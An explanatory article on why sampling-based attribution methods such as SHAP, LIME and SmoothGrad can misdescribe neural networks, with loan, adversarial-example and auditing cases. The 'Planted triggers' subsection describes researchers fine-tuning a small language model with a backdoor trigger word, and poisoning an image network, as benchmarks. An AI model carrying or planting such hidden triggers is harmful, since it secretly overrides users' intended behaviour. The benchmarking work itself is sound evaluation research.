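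Even for a linear model, the sign of an attribution doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. If risk falls steadily with credit score, SHAP gives credit score a positive attribution for everyone below the average and a negative one for everyone above it, although an extra point would lower everyone's risk by the same amount. A user who knows the model is linear can recover the slope by dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its average. For x², the same division gives the wrong sign for 58 percent of inputs, which is worse than using the attribution's sign alone.

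### Tests on trained networks

A worst case over all networks may never occur in a network trained on real data. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image, and tested the attributions on 20 inputs in two tasks. The recourse task was to determine from the attribution whether raising or lowering a feature would help more. The spurious-feature task was to determine from the attribution whether the output depended on the feature at all within the neighbourhood.

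SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. On some of the tabular datasets, more local methods such as the gradient did better, as the theory suggests. On images, every method was near chance.

The results on tables are good evidence that the theorem describes a practical problem, although with only 20 inputs, a small advantage over chance could go unnoticed. The image results need another explanation, since the theorem doesn't cover the gradient. The changes may have been too large for a slope to describe. The linear regions that Lee and colleagues measured were so small that even a faint change to a picture could cross many of them.

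### What if the model is known to be simple?

Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their definition of an informative explanation. By that definition, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow trees. SHAP values also recover the coefficients of a linear model and the separate functions of an additive model. The same attribution can therefore be useful or useless depending on what the user already knows about the model.

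The gradient is not always the better choice. Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative for their "noisy linear" functions, which stay within ε of a linear formula but may have tiny, steep wiggles. This is because the gradient at a single point may come entirely from a wiggle.

SHAP does much better here. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, and the wiggles can alter each output by at most ε, so the value is within 2ε of what the linear formula alone would give. Suppose the applicant's credit score is 640, the average is 700, and the predictions stay within 1 percentage point of some linear formula. If SHAP attributes +6 percentage points to her credit score, the formula's slope is between −0.13 and −0.07 percentage points per point of credit score. Gaining 40 points must then lower her risk by at least 0.7 percentage points, even with the least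 favourable wiggles. For a gain of 10 points, the wiggles could still reverse the effect.

This conclusion requires a guarantee that the model is nearly linear, which the attribution can't provide. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such properties, or attest that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Without either, networks A and B both remain possible, and the applicant has no reason to think either is more likely.

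### Four reasons for a refused loan

Lenders in the United States must give the main reasons when they refuse credit, and many use SHAP or LIME scores to choose those reasons. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether the four highest-scoring features include one that the applicant could change to get approved. They used three public lending data sets and simplified the features to a limited number of values so they could check every permitted change to a single feature.

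For a logistic regression on home-equity loans, 77 percent of SHAP explanations and 93 percent of LIME explanations contained no such feature. These figures overstate the methods' failures, because many applicants had no such feature to find. Of those refused, 22 percent would have been refused whatever they changed, and another 37 percent had to change at least two features together. The table counts only people for whom one change would have been enough.

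| Data set and model | Refused applicants whom one change could help | Of these, SHAP lists a feature that works | Of these, LIME lists a feature that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41% | 55% | 18% |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 25% | 70% | 27% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74% | 0% | 11% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 68% | 1% | 0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72% | 73% | 48% |
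| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76% | 75% | 77% |

In the German data, people can change only 9 of the 36 features, so lists of the top four features consist mostly of ones they can't change, such as age. When Cheon and colleagues restricted SHAP to changeable features, its success rate for the logistic regression rose from 0 to 47 percent.

The impossibility theorem can't explain the failures with logistic regression. That model's score is a linear formula, so it can't be changed far from the applicant without also changing near her. These failures arise partly because SHAP compares her with the average person. Suppose two yes-or-no features each add 10 points to an applicant's score, and she has neither. If 90 percent of people have the first and 10 percent have the second, SHAP gives the features −9 and −1. Gaining either one would add 10 points, but the second may be left off the list.

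With XGBoost and unsimplified features, Cheon and colleagues also found trained models that behave as erratically as the invented networks above. One applicant was using 99 percent of her available credit. The model would approve her if she reduced this to 66 percent, but refuse her at 55 percent. Another applicant earned 4,100 dollars a month, and a change in income could lead to approval only if it was a drop of at least 581 dollars. An explanation that lists "credit utilization" or "monthly income" would correctly name a feature that matters, but would probably still lead these applicants to make the wrong change.

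### Features inside a language model

Attributions can also score a network's internal features instead of its inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on such features in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

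They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the autoencoder's features. SHAP then scored how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. To measure a feature's effect, they set it to zero inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They did this for 100 sentences and compared two rankings of the features, one by SHAP scores for the sentence itself and one by SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences.

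When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the sentence's own scores were no better than the averaged scores at showing which features mattered. They had seemed far better when inactive features were included. For the linear classifier, their rank correlation with the size of the measured effects was 0.41, compared with −0.27 for the averaged scores. But most features are inactive in any one sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so a method can do well simply by ranking active features above inactive ones.

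| Active features only | Sentence's own scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, linear classifier | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size of effect, hidden-layer classifier | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of effect, linear classifier | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction of effect, hidden-layer classifier | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The sentence's own scores still predicted whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful" better than the averaged scores did. But correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 are so weak that a user could rarely rely on the sign of a single score. Most of the gap arose because the averaged scores tended to predict the wrong direction.

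In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. After they added a short clause with a sentiment word, a feature that had responded to the edit outranked a randomly chosen one 79 percent of the time. After they deleted a sentiment word, this fell to 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. They suggest that a deletion affects many features, each too slightly to stand out.

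These results cover one task and one layer of one small model. The SHAP scores describe the added classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2, so a low correlation could mean that the classifier and GPT-2 use different features. This is the more likely explanation for the linear classifier, because its SHAP values are exact and the change in its output when a feature is set to zero can be calculated from the coefficient.

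### Questions about the average applicant

Completeness is still useful for some questions. A lender who asks why an applicant's predicted risk is 6 percentage points above the average wants to know how the applicant differs from other people, so the answer can reasonably depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant's record.

Cheon and colleagues note that explanations of refused loans have purposes besides recourse, such as revealing mistakes in the applicant's record. A high score can suggest which entries to check first. But if the applicant finds that the lender recorded three late payments she never made, the score for late payments doesn't show whether correcting the error would get her the loan. To find out, the lender has to run the model on the corrected record.

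## What can a network do between the sampled points?

One query gives the output for a particular corrected record. Ruling out a harmful output anywhere in a neighbourhood takes far more queries, because a network can respond strongly between the queried points without this being detectable from its outputs at those points.

### Finding a spike and reporting it

The spike in the loan example came from three ReLU units. The same shape is easier to study on a scale from 0 to 1:

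f(x) = 100 × [ReLU(x − 0.40) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.41) + ReLU(x − 0.42)].

Suppose a network's output peaks at 1 when x = 0.41 and is 0 outside the range from 0.40 to 0.42. We explain the input x = 0.5, where the slope is 0, and take the whole range from 0 to 1 as the neighbourhood. The spike fills 2 percent of that range, like the loan spike, so 100 random queries all miss it about 13 percent of the time.

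Finding the spike barely changes the attribution, though. With unlimited queries, the slope of the fitted line is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x. The average output is 0.01, the area under the spike, and the average of x·f(x) is 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.0041. The covariance is 0.0041 − 0.5 × 0.01 = −0.0009, and dividing it by the variance, 1/12, gives a slope of about −0.011. A user would conclude that x hardly matters, although moving it from 0.5 to 0.41 raises the output from 0 to 1. Averaging the slope of f over the range instead gives exactly 0.

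In a typical run of 100 queries, two land on the spike, but the other 98 dilute their effect on the fit. Printing the largest output and the input that produced it would solve this problem, but the methods described so far return only one score per feature.

The spike becomes harder to find with more features. A second layer of ReLU units can output the smallest of three such spikes, one for each of three features, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). This output is positive only where all three features lie between 0.40 and 0.42, a region that fills 0.02³, or 0.0008 percent, of the cube of possible inputs. It takes about 374,000 random queries to have a 95 percent chance of hitting this region. The spike raises the average output over the cube by only two millionths.

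### How narrow can a spike be?

A limit on how fast the output can change also limits how narrow a spike can be. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest rate at which the output can change, measured here per unit of the largest change in any single feature. Bilodeau and colleagues use L to calculate how many queries are enough to test whether a group of features, such as the pixels of a watermark, affects the output.

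Suppose the group has p features, each of which can rise by up to δ, and let f be the resulting change in the output. The test has to distinguish models in which f never exceeds 0 from models in which f reaches at least ε for some combination of increases.

1. Suppose f reaches ε at some point. Since it can fall by at most L per unit, it stays above 0 wherever every feature is less than ε/L away from that point.
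2. These positions form a cube with sides of length 2ε/L. The whole neighbourhood has sides of length δ, so the cube fills a share of (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ.
3. The probability that n random queries all miss the cube is (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ.
4. The test reports an effect if any query gives f above 0. It never raises a false alarm, and it misses a real effect with at most the probability in step 3.

Bilodeau and colleagues use a threshold of 0 for the test in their formal proof, but their main text describes it informally with a threshold of ε. With ε, the test would fail on the narrowest spike, because only the tip of that spike reaches ε and a random query practically never lands on a single point.

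Their example has ten pixels, L = 1, a rise of up to 0.05 in each pixel and an output change of 0.01. The cube then fills 0.4¹⁰ of the neighbourhood, or about one part in 9,500. They state that roughly 20,000 queries detect the effect more than 90 percent of the time, but the formula gives 88 percent for 20,000 queries and 90 percent for about 22,000.

Step 2 also assumes that the whole cube lies inside the neighbourhood. If the output peaks only when all ten pixels rise by the full 0.05, the peak is in a corner, and the neighbourhood contains just 1/2¹⁰ of the cube. The number of queries for 90 percent sensitivity is then about a thousand times larger:

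| Features | Peak well inside the neighbourhood | Peak in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million |
| 20 | 209 million | 220 trillion |
| 64 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |

The growth is exponential because each additional feature multiplies the number of queries by Lδ/(2ε), which is 2.5 here, or by 5 in the corner case. With ten features, doubling the Lipschitz constant L multiplies the number of queries by 1,024. If L were 100, as it is for the spike network, even a peak well inside the neighbourhood would take about 2 × 10²⁴ queries.

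Choosing the queries better helps only a little in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues divide the neighbourhood into cubes of side 2ε/L and note that n queries can fall in at most n of them. The network may have a spike in a cube where queries rarely or never fall, and it looks flat until one does. This holds even if the program uses all earlier outputs and gradients to choose each query.

The three-feature spike could be in any of 125,000 cubes. No strategy that avoids false alarms can guarantee 90 percent sensitivity with fewer than 112,500 queries, and random sampling needs about 288,000 to reach the same sensitivity. A regular grid of about 141,000 points would always find the spike, but the user would need to know L to choose the spacing.

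### Why noise misses adversarial examples

These numbers are for the worst-case function with a given Lipschitz constant, and a trained network may have no isolated spikes. But adversarial examples show that random sampling can also miss a broad response. Inputs that the network classifies differently from a particular image can fill half of the input space and still make up almost none of that image's neighbourhood.

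Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance ε from the image, and a program draws random points from a ball of radius 2ε around it. With one feature, a quarter of the points cross the boundary. With three features, 16 percent do. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that for n features and a ball of radius r, the probability of crossing is at most

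½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

For r = 2ε and 100 features, this is less than one in 3 million. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 features, it is less than 10⁻¹⁹².

To cross the decision boundary, a perturbation has to move far enough in one particular direction. Random noise is spread across all n input values, so typically only about 1/√n of its length lies in that direction. Take a network that is linear near a photograph with 150,528 colour values, and suppose each slope is either +0.0001 or −0.0001. If we change every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 0.15. If we choose the directions at random, most of the effects cancel and the output typically changes by about 0.0004. The ratio is about 388, the square root of 150,528. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), linear classifiers in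 general tolerate random noise that is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √n.

Sutton and colleagues compared gradient-based and random perturbations on trained networks. They ran a gradient-based attack on each test image. Where it succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, each up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest successful attack. The last three columns give the share of these images that the network misclassified under at least one random perturbation. A dash means they did not run the test.

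| Images | Features | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

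The first three rows are medians over several two-class problems. The results support the main claim, but the flat-boundary formula predicts the actual rates poorly. For CIFAR-10 and noise up to 10 times as long, it predicts that 2,000 perturbations would succeed on at most 0.02 percent of images, but they succeeded on 41 percent. One possible reason is that the attack didn't find the shortest route to the boundary. If the true boundary were at 60 percent of the distance the attack found, the formula would predict a success rate above 50 percent. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

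Noise can easily push an image across the boundary if the image is close enough to it. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows, and the chance that noise crosses the boundary doesn't vanish. The problem therefore arises when images are some distance from the boundary, which also makes a classifier look stable in ordinary tests. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images barely reduced the networks' vulnerability to attacks and made them much less accurate.

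SmoothGrad and C-LIME can therefore produce an accurate attribution from noisy copies that all keep the original class, even when an adversarial example lies much closer to the image than any of those copies. If the network is linear all the way to the decision boundary, the scores still give the slopes, and so the direction of an attack, but they don't show how far away the boundary is.

### What masks leave out

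Trying all of the more than 10¹⁹ on-off masks for 64 segments would still leave most changes to the picture untested, because each mask either keeps a segment unchanged or replaces it fully with the baseline.

With an input of 0.5 and a baseline of 0, the one-feature spike has only two masks, which set the feature to 0.5 or 0. The output is 0 for both, so the feature's score is exactly 0, with no sampling error. Yet lowering the feature from 0.5 to 0.41 would raise the output to 1.

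The Sobol method can also partly dim a feature. A mask that sets the feature to a random value between 0 and 0.5 lands on the spike 4 percent of the time, and 100 masks all miss it in only 1.7 percent of runs. But these masks only cover values between the baseline and the input, so they would never find a spike at 0.6. They also move all the pixels in a segment towards the baseline together, so they can't reproduce an adversarial perturbation that brightens one pixel and darkens the next.

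A small sample of masks can give a good estimate of the average output and still miss unusual outputs. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and unusual ones appear on 0.01 percent of the masks. A sample of 1,000 random masks has about a 90 percent chance of missing them all, and finding at least one with 95 percent probability takes about 30,000 masks. But the unusual outputs can change the average by at most 0.0001, and an equal-weight LIME score, which is the difference between two averages, by at most 0.0002.

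The query bounds for Shapley values likewise guarantee nothing about any single mask. SmoothGrad is less protected because it averages slopes, and a slope can be very large in a very small region. In the loan example, a single noisy copy had a slope large enough to reverse the sign of the score.

### Attributions from directed search

An adversarial attack looks for a change of decision directly. A common version, projected gradient descent, calculates the gradient at the current input, takes a step that makes another class more likely, undoes any change that the user has ruled out, and repeats. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, use such attacks to decide which features matter. For a set of features S, they define

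ε*(S) = the length of the smallest change to the features in S alone that changes the decision.

If ε*(S) is small, the decision depends heavily on S. The definition needs no baseline, so it can give importance to parts of an image that are already black. In one example, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 7, and the explanation includes black areas that would turn the 7 into a 4 or a 0 if they were white.

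Hsieh and colleagues first tried adding the best single feature at each step, but two features may matter only in combination. Their main method, Greedy-AS, therefore tests features in random groups:

1. Start with no features chosen.
2. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the remaining features. Combine each subset with the features already chosen, and run an attack that may change only those features.
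3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the length of the successful attack from the features in the subset.
4. Add the 5 percent of features that shorten the attack most, according to the formula, and return to step 2.

Ranking half of the features this way takes ten rounds, or 50,000 attacks, which is probably why Fel and colleagues say one explanation takes more than 50,000 attacks. Each attack has 100 steps, so the total is at least 5 million gradient calculations.

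Fel and colleagues found that Greedy-AS took about three minutes per ImageNet image, compared with 12 seconds for RISE. To finish in three minutes, the full version of Greedy-AS would have to do its 5 million gradient calculations at about 28,000 per second, far too many for the single graphics card they used. They probably ran a smaller version, and the full one would take much longer.

A single round may be enough for some purposes. To compare rankings, Hsieh and colleagues attacked only the top-ranked features, from the top 5 percent up to the top 45 percent, and combined the lengths of the changes into one number. A lower number is better because a good ranking starts with the features that an attacker can exploit with small changes.

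| Ranking | Handwritten digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 44.0 |
| One round of Greedy-AS | 83.6 | 47.1 |
| Best single feature at each step | 171.6 | 58.5 |
| Gradient | 91.7 | 45.5 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 60.0 |
| Random order | 193.8 | 56.1 |

On ImageNet, SHAP's ranking did slightly worse than a random order at finding the pixels where small changes alter the decision. Estimation error may be part of the reason, since Hsieh and colleagues describe SHAP's ImageNet maps as rather noisy. The comparison also favours Greedy-AS, which they designed for this measure, and probably the plain gradient, because the attack used to measure the lengths also follows gradients. One round of Greedy-AS came close to the full method in this test, but fell further behind in a second test, which kept the top-ranked features fixed and attacked the rest.

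### When an attack finds nothing

It is easy to check whether an attack succeeded by running the network on the altered input and seeing whether the decision changes. A successful attack proves that ε*(S) is no larger than the length of the change to the input. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one.

In the spike example, the gradient at x = 0.5 is zero, so an attack that starts there doesn't move, however many steps it takes. Random starting points help only if one lands on the spike, and each has a 2 percent chance, the same as an ordinary random query. By contrast, Sutton and colleagues prove that in their linear model, where the class boundary is flat, the gradient always points along the shortest route across the boundary.

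In the experiments with images of clothing, the attack failed on 47 percent of test images. Some of these images may have no adversarial example nearby, and a better attack might have succeeded on others. We can't determine from the success rate alone how many images fall into each group.

Failed attacks also affect the scores of methods such as Greedy-AS. Fel and colleagues point out that an attack that finds nothing can leave the method without a score. If an attack finds a change of length 3 when one of length 2 exists, the error is harder to notice, because 3 is used as the correct value in the linear fit. Drawing more subsets reduces the error from random sampling, but not the error from an attack that repeatedly overestimates the length.

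Showing that no smaller change exists requires a lower bound on ε*(S), which verification methods can compute. Hsieh and colleagues considered these methods but used attacks instead, because verification was too slow and often gave much looser estimates.

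## How can one tell whether a sampled attribution is right?

Repeating a run can reveal estimation error, but two runs can give nearly the same scores even when those scores describe the network badly. To check whether the scores describe the network well, researchers usually alter the input and see whether the output changes as the scores predict. Others build a model or data set whose important features they already know.

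### Four common scores

Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with RISE, test the order of the features. Deletion works as follows:

1. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the first feature with a baseline and record the output, then replace the first two, and continue until none are left.
3. Calculate the area under the curve of outputs. A low area is good, because the output should fall quickly if the top features matter.

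Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a high area is good.

In the three-feature example f(z) = 2·z₁ + z₂·z₃, deleting the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives outputs of 3, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1. The order 2, 3, 1 gives 3, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1.75. A lower average is better, so the first ranking does better on the deletion test. The test uses only the order of the scores, so an attribution of 2, 0.6 and 0.5 gets the same result as one of 100, 2 and 1.

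μFidelity does use the sizes. It draws random sets of k features, replaces each set with the baseline, and calculates the correlation between the sum of the set's scores and the fall in the output. Fel and colleagues set k to 20 percent of the features. Because every set has the same size, subtracting a constant from all scores leaves the correlation unchanged. With k = 2, the Shapley values 2, 0.5 and 0.5 reach a perfect correlation of 1 in the three-feature example, but so do −0.5, −2 and −2, which all have the wrong sign.

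Hsieh and colleagues compared the rankings in the previous section using Robustness-Sr, a measure that needs no baseline. To compute it, one plots the length of the shortest successful attack on the top k features against k and takes the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. Suppose a network is linear near an input, with slopes of 4 and 3, and its decision changes when the output falls by 12. The shortest successful attack has length 3 if it changes only the first feature, 4 if it changes only the second, and 2.4 if it changes both. Over the two values of k, the ranking that puts the steeper feature first averages 2.7, and the reverse ranking averages 3.2.

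### A method and its test can share a blind spot

Consider a network that adds 2 to its output if segment A is grey and 1 if segment B is bright. Both conditions hold in the image we want to explain, so the output is 3. A method with a grey baseline leaves A unchanged, so it gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1.

Deletion with a grey baseline then confirms the ranking of B above A, because the output falls sooner when B is removed first (3, 2, 2) than when A is removed first (3, 3, 2). With a black baseline, deletion favours the opposite ranking, because the output falls faster when A is removed first (3, 1, 0) than when B is removed first (3, 2, 0). The result changes with the baseline even though the network, the image and the two rankings are the same.

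Fel and colleagues replace pixels with random values instead, as Hsieh and colleagues recommend. Random values rarely match the original pixels, but they produce speckled pictures unlike anything in the training data. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, consider this a basic defect of such tests. If the output falls, the replacement may have removed an important feature, or the network may be reacting to an unnatural picture.

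ROAR, another test, avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network on data with the top-ranked features removed. But the retrained network is a different function, as Yang and colleagues point out, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence about the original network. ROAR also requires a lot of computation for sampling methods because it needs a ranking for every training record. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on tabular data, uses only 500 records for LIME's ranking in this test and the full training set for the other methods.

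Fel and colleagues note that Greedy-AS builds its rankings with the same attack that Robustness-Sr uses, which biases the comparison in favour of Greedy-AS. Robustness-Sr can also penalise a correct ranking when the attack misses the smallest change. If the attack in the two-feature example missed the change of length 3 and returned one of length 5, the correct ranking would average 3.7 and score worse than the wrong one.

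The four scores can disagree completely about which method is best. Fel and colleagues measured them on ImageNet photographs with the network VGG16:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-Sr (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.809 |
| Occlusion | 0.100 | 0.266 | 0.026 | 0.821 |
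| RISE | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.154 | 0.818 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.612 |

SmoothGrad comes first on deletion but close to last on insertion, probably because its highest scores fall on scattered pixels. Replacing those pixels with random values covers the picture in speckle, which can disrupt the network whether or not the pixels mattered, and restoring them to a noisy picture doesn't produce a recognisable object. RISE has the highest μFidelity of the 11 methods in the study, but its correlation of 0.154 accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in how far the output falls.

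A good test result is still useful if the test makes the kind of change the user cares about. For example, someone who wants to know which segments to hide can reasonably choose a method by its deletion score, provided they use the same baseline as the test.

### The data's answer and the model's answer

If we know in advance which features the model uses, we don't have to infer them from its responses to altered inputs. We rarely know this for photographs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that marking the bird in a bird photograph doesn't show which features the network should have used, because the network may recognise the species partly by the background. The paper places six kinds of geometric shape on busy pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that the background carries no information about the class. It tests methods that read a network's internal activations,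 but the same images could be used to test sampling methods.

Even with simulated data, the network may not use the features that generated the labels. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) trains a random forest on data with three informative features and seven redundant ones, made by mixing the informative features with noise. It then runs LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases and takes the top three features as LIME's answer. When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME agreed much better with the forest's own ranking of features than with the three original features, because the forest relied on the redundant ones. The two levels of agreement became similar only when noise made up at least 70 percent of the mixture. A test that accepted only the three original features would therefore have given LIME a lower score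 even though it described the forest correctly.

Noisy labels can have a similar effect, because a network that fits some of the noise may use features that the designers meant to be irrelevant. In two of the simulated tasks in *AGOP-IxG*, the labels are noisy enough that even a perfect classifier would be right only about 84 percent of the time.

### SmoothGrad fails one test and passes another

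Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated outcomes as a sum of separate effects:

Y = β₀ + β₁·g(X₁) + … + β₁₂·g(X₁₂) + noise,

where g is the same simple function for all features, such as a straight line. They trained 200 networks on 2,000 records each. For every feature, they then calculated the correlation across 1,000 test records between its true contribution, βⱼ·g(xⱼ), and its attribution score.

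SHAP's scores correlated strongly with the true contributions, especially for large effects. SmoothGrad's correlations for continuous features scattered around zero, as random guesses would. But SmoothGrad estimates slopes, and the test compared its scores with contributions. If Y rises by 1 for each unit of X₁, the correct slope is 1 for everybody, but the contribution depends on each person's X₁ and can be −2 for one person and +2 for another.

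Their next test measured only whether each method could identify the features that affected the outcome. Ten of the 20 features did, and the ten features with the largest absolute scores counted as a method's selection. SmoothGrad was nearly perfect for linear effects and did very well for nonlinear ones with little training data, but it did poorly for categorical features. Methods based on Shapley values were the most reliable overall, and versions designed for neural networks did better than the general SHAP method.

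The correlation in the first test also doesn't reveal a badly chosen baseline. When effects simply add up, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The simulations contain no interactions or correlated features, which cause most of the difficulties described in earlier sections.

### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks themselves, so there is no doubt about what each network computes. Each network performs one operation, such as adding up its inputs or returning "true" only if all inputs are true. The table gives the mean squared error between the attribution scores and the expected scores for 1,000 records, averaged over five trials.

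| What the network does | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Some features cancel others | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Some features change the weight of others | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Logical AND | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

All three methods pass the weighted-sum test, and permutation sampling does best on the others. The researchers attribute the poorer results of LIME and KernelSHAP to fitting a linear formula to a nonlinear network. That may be right for LIME, but KernelSHAP and permutation sampling estimate the same values if they use the same baseline, so the gap between 0.355 and 0.010 is probably estimation error. Ten features have only 1,024 possible masks, and querying all of them would remove that error.

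The expected answers also depend on a baseline, because Lee, Wong and colleagues derive them by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually 0. They depend on how the inputs are replaced, too. In the three-feature example, hiding one feature at a time gives 2, 1 and 1. If a test used these numbers as the correct answers, exact Shapley values would have a mean squared error of 0.17.

Permutation sampling's error for the logical AND rose from 0.010 on the handmade networks to 0.045 on ordinary networks trained on the same data. The trained networks predicted the data almost perfectly, so they probably differed from the handmade ones on masked inputs that training didn't cover.

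### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, makes a full-sized network depend on a known part of its input. Lee, Wong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to give one fixed response whenever a certain word appears in the prompt. They then measured roughly what share of the attribution fell on that word.

In the version that responded most reliably, hiding one word at a time assigned all of the attribution to the trigger. Permutation sampling assigned it 67 percent, LIME 37 percent and KernelSHAP 14 percent. Permutation sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods, so its figure comes from 100 prompts instead of 1,000. In the less reliable version, no method assigned more than 8 percent to the trigger. The methods may have failed, or the rest of the prompt may have affected the response more than the designers intended.

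Hiding one word at a time gave a perfect result only because there was a single trigger. Two interchangeable triggers would both have scored zero, like the two identical watermarks in the earlier X-ray example.

Yang and colleagues avoid an artificial baseline for images by using a backdoor. They retrain a network on pictures with a trigger pattern and wrong labels, then explain its prediction for a picture with the trigger. They replace the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean original and check whether the correct prediction returns. The replacements come from a real photograph, which a perfect attribution would restore exactly. Success shows that a method can find a strong, compact cue, but a network's natural cues may be weaker and more spread out.

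### Auditing explanations without choosing the queries

All of these tests require running the model, which a refused loan applicant usually can't do. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what applicants could establish by pooling their records, the lender's decisions, and the explanations they received.

They treat an explanation for a person x as a region around x plus a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. For example, the region could contain everyone with a similar income and credit score, and the rule could be "refuse". They then define three quantities:

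- **Local loss** is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree.
- **Explainability loss** is the share of all people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor chooses.
- **Locality**, written λ, is the probability that a randomly drawn person falls in the smallest region that any explanation uses.

Suppose a region contains 1 percent of all applicants. If 10,000 applicants pool their data, about 100 fall in the region, and the auditor can estimate a local loss of 10 percent with a typical error of 3 percentage points. If the region contains one applicant in a million, the chance that the pool includes another person from it is about 1 percent.

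Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can succeed with a number of records that, apart from logarithmic factors, grows as

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²).

Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the explainability loss, and ε₁ is the permitted relative error around γ. For example, an auditor might want to estimate the share of bad explanations to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. If γ is 10 percent and ε₁ is 0.5, she may misjudge explanations with a local loss between 5 and 15 percent. With the constants in the proof, 3.7 million records are enough if λ is 1 percent, and 36 billion are enough if λ is one in a million.

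The proof is cautious. Its auditor needs about 2,100 people in each region she checks, and with λ at 1 percent, 240,000 records would almost certainly supply them. But no refinement removes the dependence on λ, because they also prove a lower bound. For any auditor who has at most

1 / (2592·λ^(1−8ε))

records, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ for which her estimate is wrong with probability at least one third. The result requires tolerances below 1/48 and a λ smaller than ε₂². For ε = 0.02 and λ = 10⁻¹², it rules out a reliable audit with 4.6 million records.

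An auditor cannot always make up for having few people in each region by combining evidence from many regions. Suppose each region contains one other person. If every explanation has a local loss of 10 percent, about one in ten of these people contradicts the rule. The same happens if half of the explanations are perfect and half have a local loss of 20 percent. With γ at 15 percent, the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 50 percent in the second, yet the data look alike. A few more people per region would separate these two cases, but the proof constructs others that require more people per region to tell apart, and the number required grows as 1/ε.

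### Why many features make the regions too small

A linear rule can follow a curved decision boundary only over a short distance, and in many dimensions a small region contains very little of the data. On a sphere in 30 dimensions, halving the radius of a small patch divides its area by about 2²⁹, or more than 500 million.

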